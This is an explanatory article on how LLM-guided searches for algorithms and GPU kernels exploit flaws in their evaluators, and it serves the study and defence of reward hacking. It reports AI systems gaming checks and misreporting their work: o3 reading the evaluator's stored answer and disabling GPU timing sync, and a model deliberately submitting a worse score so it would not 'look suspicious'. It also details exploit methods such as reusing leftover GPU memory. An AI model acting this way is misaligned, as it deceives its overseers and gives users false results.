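# Evaluator exploitation in LLM-guided discovery of algorithms, programs and GPU kernels

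## How does an LLM-guided search for programs work, and what does its evaluator check?

LLM-guided program search is a way to find new algorithms, mathematical objects and fast low-level code. A large language model (LLM) writes a program, other software runs it and scores it, and the best-scoring programs go back into the model's prompt as examples for the next attempt. After thousands or millions of attempts, the best program can beat anything people had written for the task. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, are well-known systems of this kind. The AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI released in 2025, applies the same method to code for graphics processors. Google runs some AlphaEvolve results in its data centers, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

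A candidate is a program that the model submits for scoring. The evaluator is all the code that runs and scores candidates, and the verifier is the part of the evaluator that checks whether an output is valid. People read only a tiny fraction of the candidates, so the evaluator alone determines which ones the search keeps. An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator or the task. More generally, gaining score without achieving what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

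### The loop in FunSearch

The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch with one such problem, the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set for each *n*, but they know its exact size only up to *n* = 6.

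The user of FunSearch supplies an "evaluate" function, a simple starting program (the seed) and, if possible, a skeleton that stays fixed. For cap sets the skeleton builds the collection one list at a time, always adding the list with the highest priority that does not break the rule. The LLM rewrites only the short function that assigns priorities, which at the start gives every list the same value. The search then runs in a circle:

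1. The system draws two earlier priority functions from an archive, favoring high scorers. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1, followed by the empty heading of a version 2.
2. The LLM fills in version 2. This is the new candidate.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate inside the skeleton on chosen inputs, here several values of *n*, and combines the results into one score, for example their average. It discards candidates that run out of time or memory or return something invalid.
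4. The remaining candidates enter the archive with their scores, and the next round begins.

The archive consists of separate populations, or "islands". Every four hours the system wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program of a surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical results form a cluster, and the system picks cluster *i* with probability

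Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strict the selection is. With T = 1, a cluster that scores 12 is about seven times as likely to supply an example as one that scores 10. Inside a cluster the system prefers shorter programs. Nothing else about a program's merit enters the choice.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the LLM, typically with 15 processes writing programs and 150 scoring them. The search found a cap set of 512 lists for *n* = 8, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 runs found one that large. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) applied FunSearch to old programming contests. The search evaluated about 10,500 programs in two hours, and most of the best solutions needed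 at least 10 to 30 successive improvements.

### AlphaEvolve and its two modes

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the same search loop but expands every part of it. The system draws a parent program and several others from the archive, asks an LLM for a list of edits to the parent, applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the result. The user marks the blocks of code that the LLM may change. These blocks can cover most of a program, whereas FunSearch let the LLM change only one function inside a fixed skeleton.

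| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| LLM samples | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
| Scores | one | one or several |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) called the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected, and described most of the other differences as normal engineering progress. With so few candidates, Novikov and colleagues could use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. Each candidate faces small, quick tests first and goes on to harder ones only if it does well. A separate LLM call can also grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic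 Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that the evaluator finds correct return to the archive. AlphaEvolve is now also a commercial product, and in its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks customers for code that already works and the measures by which to improve it.

What evolves depends on the user's aim. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode. In this mode, each candidate is a program that looks for a mathematical construction. It receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds in that time. One slow, expensive LLM call thus starts a search that uses little compute to go through perhaps millions of constructions. The program may be badly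 written, succeed by luck or be impossible to understand. This does not affect the result, because the mathematical claim rests only on the construction, which anyone can recheck.

In generalizer mode, the program itself is the result, since it must produce a good construction for every size *n*. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. The evaluator built each candidate's sets for many large primes *p*, scaled their sizes to make them comparable, and averaged them. A good average is evidence of a general pattern but doesn't prove it. The mathematicians used another AI system, Deep Think, rather than the evaluator, to obtain a proof that a three-dimensional construction works for every prime of a certain type.

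### GPU kernels and KernelBench

Much of the evidence about exploits comes from GPU kernels, which are a different kind of program. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of small threads at once, and a kernel is a program that carries out one operation across them. To add two long columns of numbers, for instance, each thread finds its position, reads the two entries there and writes their sum. Multiplying matrices fast is much harder. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, so a good kernel loads data once and does as much as possible with it before writing anything back. Doing several operations in one such pass is called fusion. Fast kernels save money and energy in every AI system that uses them. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes writing them as a concrete bottleneck in AI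 development.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the test that most later work on LLM-written kernels builds on. It has 250 tasks in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. Each task contains a reference implementation, which is the trusted program whose output a kernel must match, and a function that generates random inputs. The LLM writes a replacement, usually with kernels in CUDA, the language for Nvidia's GPUs. The original evaluator then did the following:

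- It compiled the candidate and ran it and the reference on five random inputs. The numbers varied and the shape of the input stayed the same.
- It compared the two outputs within a tolerance, the numerical error that a verifier lets pass. *The FM Agent* (2025), on a later system that tightened the limit to 10⁻⁴, gives the original value as 10⁻².
- It ran each program three times to warm up and then timed 100 runs, using the average.
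- It divided the reference's time by the candidate's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel 1, the speedup is 2.

The summary measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as a baseline program. With *p* = 1, it is the share on which the kernel is correct and beats the baseline. On single operations, DeepSeek-R1's kernels beat PyTorch's default mode on 12% of tasks, and the same kernels beat its compiled mode on 38%. The compiled mode was easier to beat because its overhead slows small operations considerably.

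Some of the speedups were real. One kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix 13 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off the diagonal, so the kernel skipped the zeros and just scaled each row of the other matrix.

### Training on the score, and agents that work for hours

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the LLM never changes, and progress accumulates in the archive. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model, using the evaluator's score as a reward to make high-scoring output more likely. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a kernel-writing model this way on 180 KernelBench tasks. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. For each task, the model made 16 parallel attempts of four turns each, and after every turn it saw the evaluator's feedback and tried again.

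Training then compared each turn's reward with the average for that task. To credit rough drafts that led to better kernels, a turn's reward was its own score plus the scores of later turns, each multiplied by 0.4 for every turn in between. A broken first draft (score 0), followed by a correct kernel at baseline speed (1.3) and then one twice as fast (2.3), would earn 0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89. On 100 unseen tasks, with 16 attempts at each, the share of tasks solved rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10.

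Other groups set the reward differently, which affects how much reward a flawed measurement can produce. *CUDA-L1* (2025) counts a program as correct if it matches the reference on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in KernelBench. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) caps the rewarded speedup at 16-fold to keep extreme values from dominating training. The *Kevin* formula has no cap, so a timing error that made a kernel look 1,000 times as fast would produce a reward of about 1,000.

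A third arrangement lets an LLM agent edit, compile, test and measure code over many steps. In *MaxKernel* (2026), which targets Google's AI chips, the agent first writes tests from the reference code. The system then freezes the tests so that later steps cannot alter them to make a bad kernel pass. Next, the agent plans a change, writes it, tests it and measures the speed. The system keeps every successful version in case a later one is worse. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), one agent studies the best kernel so far and proposes directions, and several others write code on separate GPUs. The evaluation procedure is again fixed.

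Freezing the tests prevents tampering, but a kernel can still pass them with an error they don't cover. *MaxKernel*'s statement that a kernel which passes the frozen tests is guaranteed to be functionally sound is therefore too strong.

### Soundness, completeness and specification

Suppose a program's specification, the statement of what it should do, is to sort a list of people by age. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid output, and complete if it never rejects a valid one. A verifier that checks only that the ages in the output never decrease is not sound, because it accepts an empty list whatever the input. Another verifier compares the output with that of a trusted program, position by position. It is sound but not complete, because if Ann and Bob are both 40 and the trusted program puts Ann first, it rejects a valid list with Bob first. A third verifier, which checks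 that the ages never decrease and that the output contains exactly the same people as the input, is both sound and complete.

Even the third verifier can accept a program that doesn't do what the user needs. For example, the user may have needed people of equal age in alphabetical order but never written that down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that uncovering such unstated requirements was a large part of the work. Subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints before the search gave them valid solutions.

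The cap set verifier can be exact. For any two lists, only one third list would bring the sum to zero, so a computer can check all 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 and confirm that the third list is always missing. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. Novikov and colleagues did something similar in their search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Their evaluator rounded every entry of a candidate solution to a whole or half number before testing it.

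A verifier can rarely require a kernel's output to match the expected result exactly. Computers round as they calculate, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. The verifier therefore needs some tolerance to avoid rejecting correct kernels, but if the tolerance is too wide, it accepts incorrect ones.

Even a sound verifier that checks a program's output on five inputs establishes only that the program is correct on those five. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, so evaluators usually test on random inputs instead. To check how much their five inputs might miss, they ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every test both times, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest did not compile, crashed or returned output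 of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some tests and failed others.

That is reasonable evidence that five inputs were enough for those kernels. It is weaker evidence that five are enough for the winner of a long search, which was selected because it passed the tests, and it is no evidence about inputs of other shapes. When AlphaEvolve sped up code for attention, the core operation of today's language models, Novikov and colleagues used random inputs during the search and then had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

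Some programs are judged by the quality of their results rather than by whether they are correct for all inputs. For example, FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, where every packing that fits is valid and the aim is to use few bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested the finished rule on inputs not used in the search. On the largest of four standard collections, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit, a common rule. This is a reason to trust the rule on similar inputs, but it does not guarantee performance in the worst case.

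### Three ways a score can mislead

A high score can be wrong because the verifier accepted an invalid output. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark by its makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that METR found tasks whose correct outputs were all within the 10⁻² tolerance of zero, so a kernel that writes only zeros would pass.

An evaluator can also give a valid program the wrong score by measuring it badly. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds on a fast GPU, so the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could make up most of the measured time and hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. The Stanford group then enlarged the inputs, which raised the running time of one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Worse errors occur when the timer tracks one queue of GPU work while the kernel runs in another.

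Finally, a flawed task or baseline can make a speedup meaningless even when the output is valid and the timing is accurate. One pattern that METR flagged takes the mean of a softmax, which turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that sum to one, so the mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel can return that constant without reading its input and still be correct on every input and faster than the reference. METR's filters removed 43 tasks for this and other defects. A slow baseline also makes results misleading, because an ordinary kernel then shows a large speedup.

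These faults need different fixes. A tighter tolerance would catch the kernel that writes zeros but not the softmax kernel, whose output is correct.

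## Why does such a search find the flaws in its evaluator?

A flaw in the evaluator may be triggered by very few programs, but a search that tries thousands needs to hit it only once. The exploit's high score then keeps it in the archive, where it serves as an example for later programs. This can happen even if the LLM never identifies the flaw, though some recent models do identify such flaws and write exploits anyway.

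### How a rare exploit becomes a likely winner

Suppose that each candidate has the same probability *q* of being an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that none of *N* candidates is an exploit is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

| Exploits among candidates | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
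| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

In a FunSearch run of a million candidates, even a one-in-a-million exploit has a 63% chance of turning up.

An exploit ranks first if its score is the highest. The hardware limits how fast a legitimate kernel can run, but nothing comparable limits a false measurement. If the best legitimate kernel is twice as fast as the baseline and an exploit has a measured speedup of 50, the exploit ranks first however many legitimate kernels the search has found. Selection for the next prompt increases the exploit's advantage. If a system applied FunSearch's selection formula to raw speedups with T = 1, it would pick the exploit about 7 × 10²⁰ times as often as the legitimate kernel.

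Feeding winners back also raises *q*. Suppose that a model that sees an exploit in its prompt repeats it 30% of the time. Once one prompt in ten contains an exploit, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%, roughly 30 times the original 0.1%. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

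*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports searches that exploited the evaluator on one task, scheduling 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The evaluator accepted schedules that left out most of the transactions, and the winning program placed only three. It scored 21,277, while the best program that placed all 300 scored about 4,400. Of 120 runs with 200 candidates each, three ended with such an exploit ranked first. By the formula above, that corresponds to a *q* of about 1 in 8,000, so a typical run should contain no exploit. Yet in the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Copying from the archive could produce that pattern, but independent draws at a constant *q* could not.

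The exploit also distorted a comparison between search methods. One method, AdaEvolve, seemed to do five times as well on this task as asking the LLM for many independent programs. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, its advantage fell to 2%.

### When the argument fails

*q* varies between tasks, although the formula treats it as one fixed number. If half of all tasks have a *q* of 0.002 and the other half have no flaw that the model can reach, the average is still 0.001, but the share of searches that find an exploit within 1,000 candidates is 43%, not 63%. Longer searches can't raise that share above 50%, because they can't find an exploit in the second half of the tasks.

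The same experiments by Oved and colleagues included two geometric tasks whose evaluators check every construction they receive: packing circles into a square, and placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. None of the 120 winners on either task was an exploit. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini, all 118 winners they examined on the scheduling task placed every transaction, although the evaluator still had its flaw. So *q* depends on the model as well as the evaluator.

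For the search to select an exploit, the exploit must also score higher than legitimate solutions. A kernel with a hidden call to the reference implementation runs about as fast as the reference, so it scores lower than any legitimate kernel with a speedup of 2. It gets the top score only when no legitimate attempt is both correct and faster than the reference.

Finally, real improvements may be easier to write than exploits. Suppose that a search stops at the first candidate to reach a target, and that each candidate has probability *p* of reaching it legitimately and *q* of reaching it through an exploit. The search then ends with an exploit with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*). If *q* is 0.001, that is 9% when *p* is 0.01, but 91% when *p* is 0.0001. Exploits are therefore more likely to win on hard tasks, because *p* falls with difficulty while *q* need not. A large *p* does not give the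 same protection when the search continues and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, because a later exploit with a higher score can still replace a legitimate program.

Some exploits are so easy to find that they appear almost immediately. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for a quantity that tracks progress in an algebraic procedure. In the first few runs, candidates used a signal that changes with time, such as the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far. Such a signal effectively counts steps and gives no information about the underlying algebra.

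### Timing noise and Goodhart's law

Selecting the fastest candidate can produce a false gain even when no candidate exploits the evaluator. If 1,000 kernels are equally fast and the evaluator's timings have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2%, the largest error in a kernel's favor is on average 3.24 standard deviations. The apparent winner therefore looks about 6.5% faster than it is. With 10,000 kernels, the false gain grows only to 7.7%.

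This error is fairly easy to remove. Timing the winner again gives a new error that the search did not select. Averaging 100 independent timings reduces the error to 0.2% and the false gain to about 0.65%. Averaging does not reduce an error that shifts all 100 timings together, as when the processor runs hot.

Both noise and exploits are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

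- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high measure also chooses high noise. Timing error works this way.
- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Among kernels that report speedups between 0.5 and 3, a higher number usually means a faster kernel. Among those that report 50, it may nearly always mean an exploit.
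- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades and the students learn nothing more. A candidate that changes the evaluator's timer does the same.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that people will select by the measure.

In the paper's basic model, selection means accepting everything above a threshold. The paper also mentions evolution, in which the states selected in one generation make similar states more likely in the next. The 69 copies of the scheduling exploit are an example of this.

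The standard statistical remedy for the regressional kind is to discount the score by the share of its variation that is noise. Suppose kernels' true speeds have a standard deviation of 1% and timing errors have a standard deviation of 2%. Then only a fifth of the variance in measured speed comes from real differences between kernels. The best of 1,000 kernels will look about 7.2% faster than average, but the best estimate of its true advantage is about 1.4%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four variants, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat because it can be corrected this way. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary programs do not show where the relationship breaks down.

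The damage from selection depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal (weak Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (strong Goodhart's law). Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Ordinary timing noise has a short tail, since an error of 50% practically never occurs. Exploits make the tail long, because a broken timer can report almost any speedup. Capping the rewarded speedup shortens the tail but doesn't remove exploits whose reported speedup is below the cap.

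Noise and exploits can affect the same search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The evaluator trained each design with several random seeds to reduce noise, but the researchers still ran into what they call unintentional reward hacking. The evolved probes' improvement over the starting design was smaller in the final test than their scores during the search suggested. Either selection on noise or an exploit would produce such a shortfall.

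### Repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier

A simpler procedure than evolutionary search is to ask an LLM for programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the limits of this procedure when the tests are incomplete. They had models solve short programming tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, using the original tests as the verifier, and then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites for the same tasks. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

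Their mathematical model explains why. A program is correct with probability *r*. The verifier accepts correct programs with probability *c* (its completeness) and rejects incorrect ones with probability *s* (its soundness, here a matter of degree). Among accepted programs, the correct share is

*cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.75. They classed 58% of tasks as easy, with *r* = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with *r* = 0.13. With these values, 96% of accepted programs are correct on easy tasks, but only 37% on hard tasks. A single attempt gives a correct program 56% of the time, and unlimited attempts raise this to only about 72%.

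Each rejection also makes it more likely that the task is hard. With these numbers, 42% of all tasks are hard, compared with 83% of those still unsolved after one attempt and 97% of those still unsolved after two. Later acceptances are therefore more often wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if computing is free. In the experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown.

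The ceiling disappears if *s* = 1, because the user can then keep sampling until a correct program appears. Proof checkers and exact tests for cap sets come close to this. The analysis assumes that people wrote the tests, that all models faced the same ones, and that the verifier never rejected a correct program, which may not hold elsewhere. Stroebl and colleagues note that the false-positive rate rose steeply with more attempts for some models and only gradually for others, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

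Flaws in the evaluator do more harm in evolutionary search than in repeated sampling. Repeated sampling stops at the first accepted program, so on any one task the share of wrong answers stays the same however long the user is willing to wait. Evolutionary search keeps looking for higher scores after it has found a correct program. If an exploit can outscore every correct program, the probability that the final winner is wrong approaches 100% as the search grows. Most errors in the sampling study were also ordinary mistakes. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Sampling did not make this mistake more common, but evolutionary search would have copied it if it had raised the score.

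### Does the model have to intend the exploit?

Evolutionary computing produced exploits long before anyone combined it with language models. In its classic form, a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps those with the best scores. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected accounts from the researchers involved. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by random edits and selection:

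- Its task was to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order.
- Another evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.
- When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

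In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the evaluator scored as a gentle landing.

In this way, even short computer programs with no understanding of tests or experimenters can evolve behavior that looks like deception. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop such programs, called digital organisms, from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant separately and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates still began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, which never varied.

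Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use their collection to estimate how common exploits were. It does show that selection alone can produce them. They suggest this happens because a loophole is often easier to find than the solution the researcher wanted.

An LLM changes the kinds of exploits a search can reach. Random edits have to build an exploit through small changes that each survive selection, whereas an LLM can write dozens of coordinated lines at once. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user found that a program had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Random editing would be very unlikely to produce that in one step, but LLMs are trained on a lot of code that redefines such operations, so the ability to write the exploit doesn't prove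 an intention to cheat.

### Kevin: when only copying earns a reward

Reinforcement learning can also favor exploits that the model did not plan. Before training Kevin, the kernel-writing model, Baronio and colleagues experimented with smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. It also sometimes wrote a broken kernel with a fallback to PyTorch, or made its program inherit the reference's code.

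A copied reference is correct and runs at baseline speed, so it earned a reward of about 1.3, while a failed kernel earned 0. Training subtracted the task's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and one copies the reference, the copy ends up nearly four standard deviations above the average. If half the attempts had earned that same reward, each would be only one standard deviation above. Training therefore pushes harder toward successful attempts when they are rarer, and when the model could not write correct kernels, its successful attempts were copies.

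Baronio and colleagues therefore moved to a stronger 32-billion-parameter base model, which could earn rewards without exploits. It still found a partial exploit. In tasks that combined several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. In response, the researchers gave zero reward to any program containing PyTorch's ready-made operations, a fallback instruction or the keyword used in the inheritance trick.

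They also fixed a flaw that could let an unfinished kernel pass. The evaluator ran the reference first, and the candidate could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass, so a model could benefit from the flaw by making a mistake. They changed the order so that the candidate ran first.

### Evidence that some models know

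The evidence that models knowingly exploit their evaluators comes mainly from models dating from 2025 onward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program searched the running evaluator's memory for the answer the evaluator had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU. In code comments, o3 openly described the purpose, including the use of a "shortcut path" when the reference answer was available.

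METR then asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts. Selection within a search cannot explain these plans, because the runs had no archive of earlier winners and METR counted the plans in the model's first response.

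Selection during training could still explain the exploits. As METR points out, the models receive no reward from its tests, so the habit probably comes from earlier training on similar tasks. o3's answers about intention show that it could recognize the exploit as unwanted when asked, but not that this knowledge played a part when it wrote the code. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be in line with what users wanted.

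More recent cases show similar behavior. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an article on a later METR study, describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ofria's organisms also performed worse when tested, but the model wrote down its reason, which referred to the people checking.

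This is a change from a few years ago. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not analyze adversarial Goodhart effects because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose, but it warned that later models might be able to.

Greater model ability may reduce the share of accepted programs that pass by accident but increase deliberate exploits. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among weaker models, which rarely solve the task correctly, so accidental passes make up a larger share of their accepted programs. Ishibashi and colleagues, whose coding agents could read and change files, found more exploits among stronger models, which solve more tasks but can also analyze the evaluator well enough to attack it.

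### How to tell accident from intention

A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it knowingly exploits its evaluator, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Its response to an order not to cheat is ambiguous evidence. If the exploit is an accident, the order should change little, because the model does not know that it is cheating. But METR also saw little change in o3, whose code comments make an accident implausible.

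A better test changes what the model believes about the evaluator and measures whether its behavior changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the documents about rewarding completion and 9% after training on those about rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

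The late version's behavior depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and this dependence had grown during training. It also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training another model to exploit tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The same design could show whether exploits in a kernel search depend on what the model believes about its evaluator. One copy of the model would learn that the evaluator checks only the final number, and the other would learn that experts read every winning kernel. Both would then write kernels without scores or earlier winners in the prompt. If exploits were equally common in both groups, accident or habit would explain them better than beliefs about the evaluator. If they were much more common in the first group,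 the model would be using its beliefs about the evaluator to decide when to cheat. Adding the archive back would show how much selection also contributes to the exploits.

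## What went wrong with the AI CUDA Engineer?

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer and said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within days, outside users found that one of the most impressive kernels had passed the evaluator without computing the right answer. Sakana apologized, and in September 2025 it published a revised paper with a stricter benchmark. In March 2026, researchers at Nvidia reviewed part of Sakana's public archive of kernels.

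### The February results

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the announcement's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reports much smaller typical gains. On 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, the system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's default mode. The median speedup was 1.52x on those 186 tasks and 1.34x on all 250, which include the tasks where the system failed to match PyTorch.

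The system first translated each PyTorch task into a working CUDA kernel, then generated four candidates in each of ten rounds. Each prompt showed the LLM up to five kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel with a false speedup would appear as the best example. The system could also retrieve kernels from related tasks, so an exploit of the evaluator could spread from one task to another.

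The paper's case study on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, shows an ordinary gain. The first translation mostly called PyTorch's own operations and ran 1.04 times as fast as the original. Fusing two steps into one custom kernel in a later candidate raised the speedup to 1.32 times, and further changes raised it to about 1.4 times.

The largest speedups came from a few tasks. One of these applies a 3D convolution, normalizes the result and takes its average. The plain translation into CUDA measured 112 times as fast as PyTorch before the search had tried to speed it up. After normalization, the average hardly depends on the input, so a kernel that skipped the convolution could still pass the correctness check.

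Six days before the date on Sakana's paper, METR released a kernel study in which it warned about flawed KernelBench tasks and removed them. It measured a speedup of 1.81 with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01 when it took the best kernel from any model. Lange and colleagues cite that study but kept every task so that they could compare their results with those of Ouyang and colleagues. They say they checked their top kernels for accuracy and exploits.

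### An answer left in memory

One matrix multiplication kernel was claimed to be about 150 times faster than PyTorch. When users ran it, it was about three times slower, a slowdown that Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* also reports. The user @main_horse then found that the kernel passed the correctness check when the PyTorch reference ran first and failed when the kernel ran first.

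A correct kernel gives the same answer whatever ran before it. This one seemed to be picking up an answer that the reference had left in the GPU's memory. Suppose the correct output is 3, 7, 1, 9. The exploit can then work as follows:

1. The reference writes 3, 7, 1, 9 into a block of memory. The evaluator keeps a copy for the comparison and releases the original block.
2. PyTorch holds on to released blocks so that it can reuse them quickly, and it does not erase them.
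3. The candidate requests memory for its own output. If the size matches, it may receive the same block, which still contains 3, 7, 1, 9.
4. The candidate writes only the first number, or nothing at all.
5. The evaluator compares the block with its saved copy, finds no difference and accepts the kernel.

The kernel has done almost no work, so the measured speedup is huge. If the candidate runs first, the block contains unrelated numbers and the comparison fails.

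Testing on more inputs does not help if the reference runs first each time, because its correct output may still be in memory when the candidate starts. The evaluator can instead run the candidate first, as Baronio and colleagues did to fix the same flaw when they trained Kevin, or overwrite the memory with meaningless numbers before the candidate starts. Requesting memory without clearing it is not in itself evidence of an exploit, since correct kernels usually do the same to save time.

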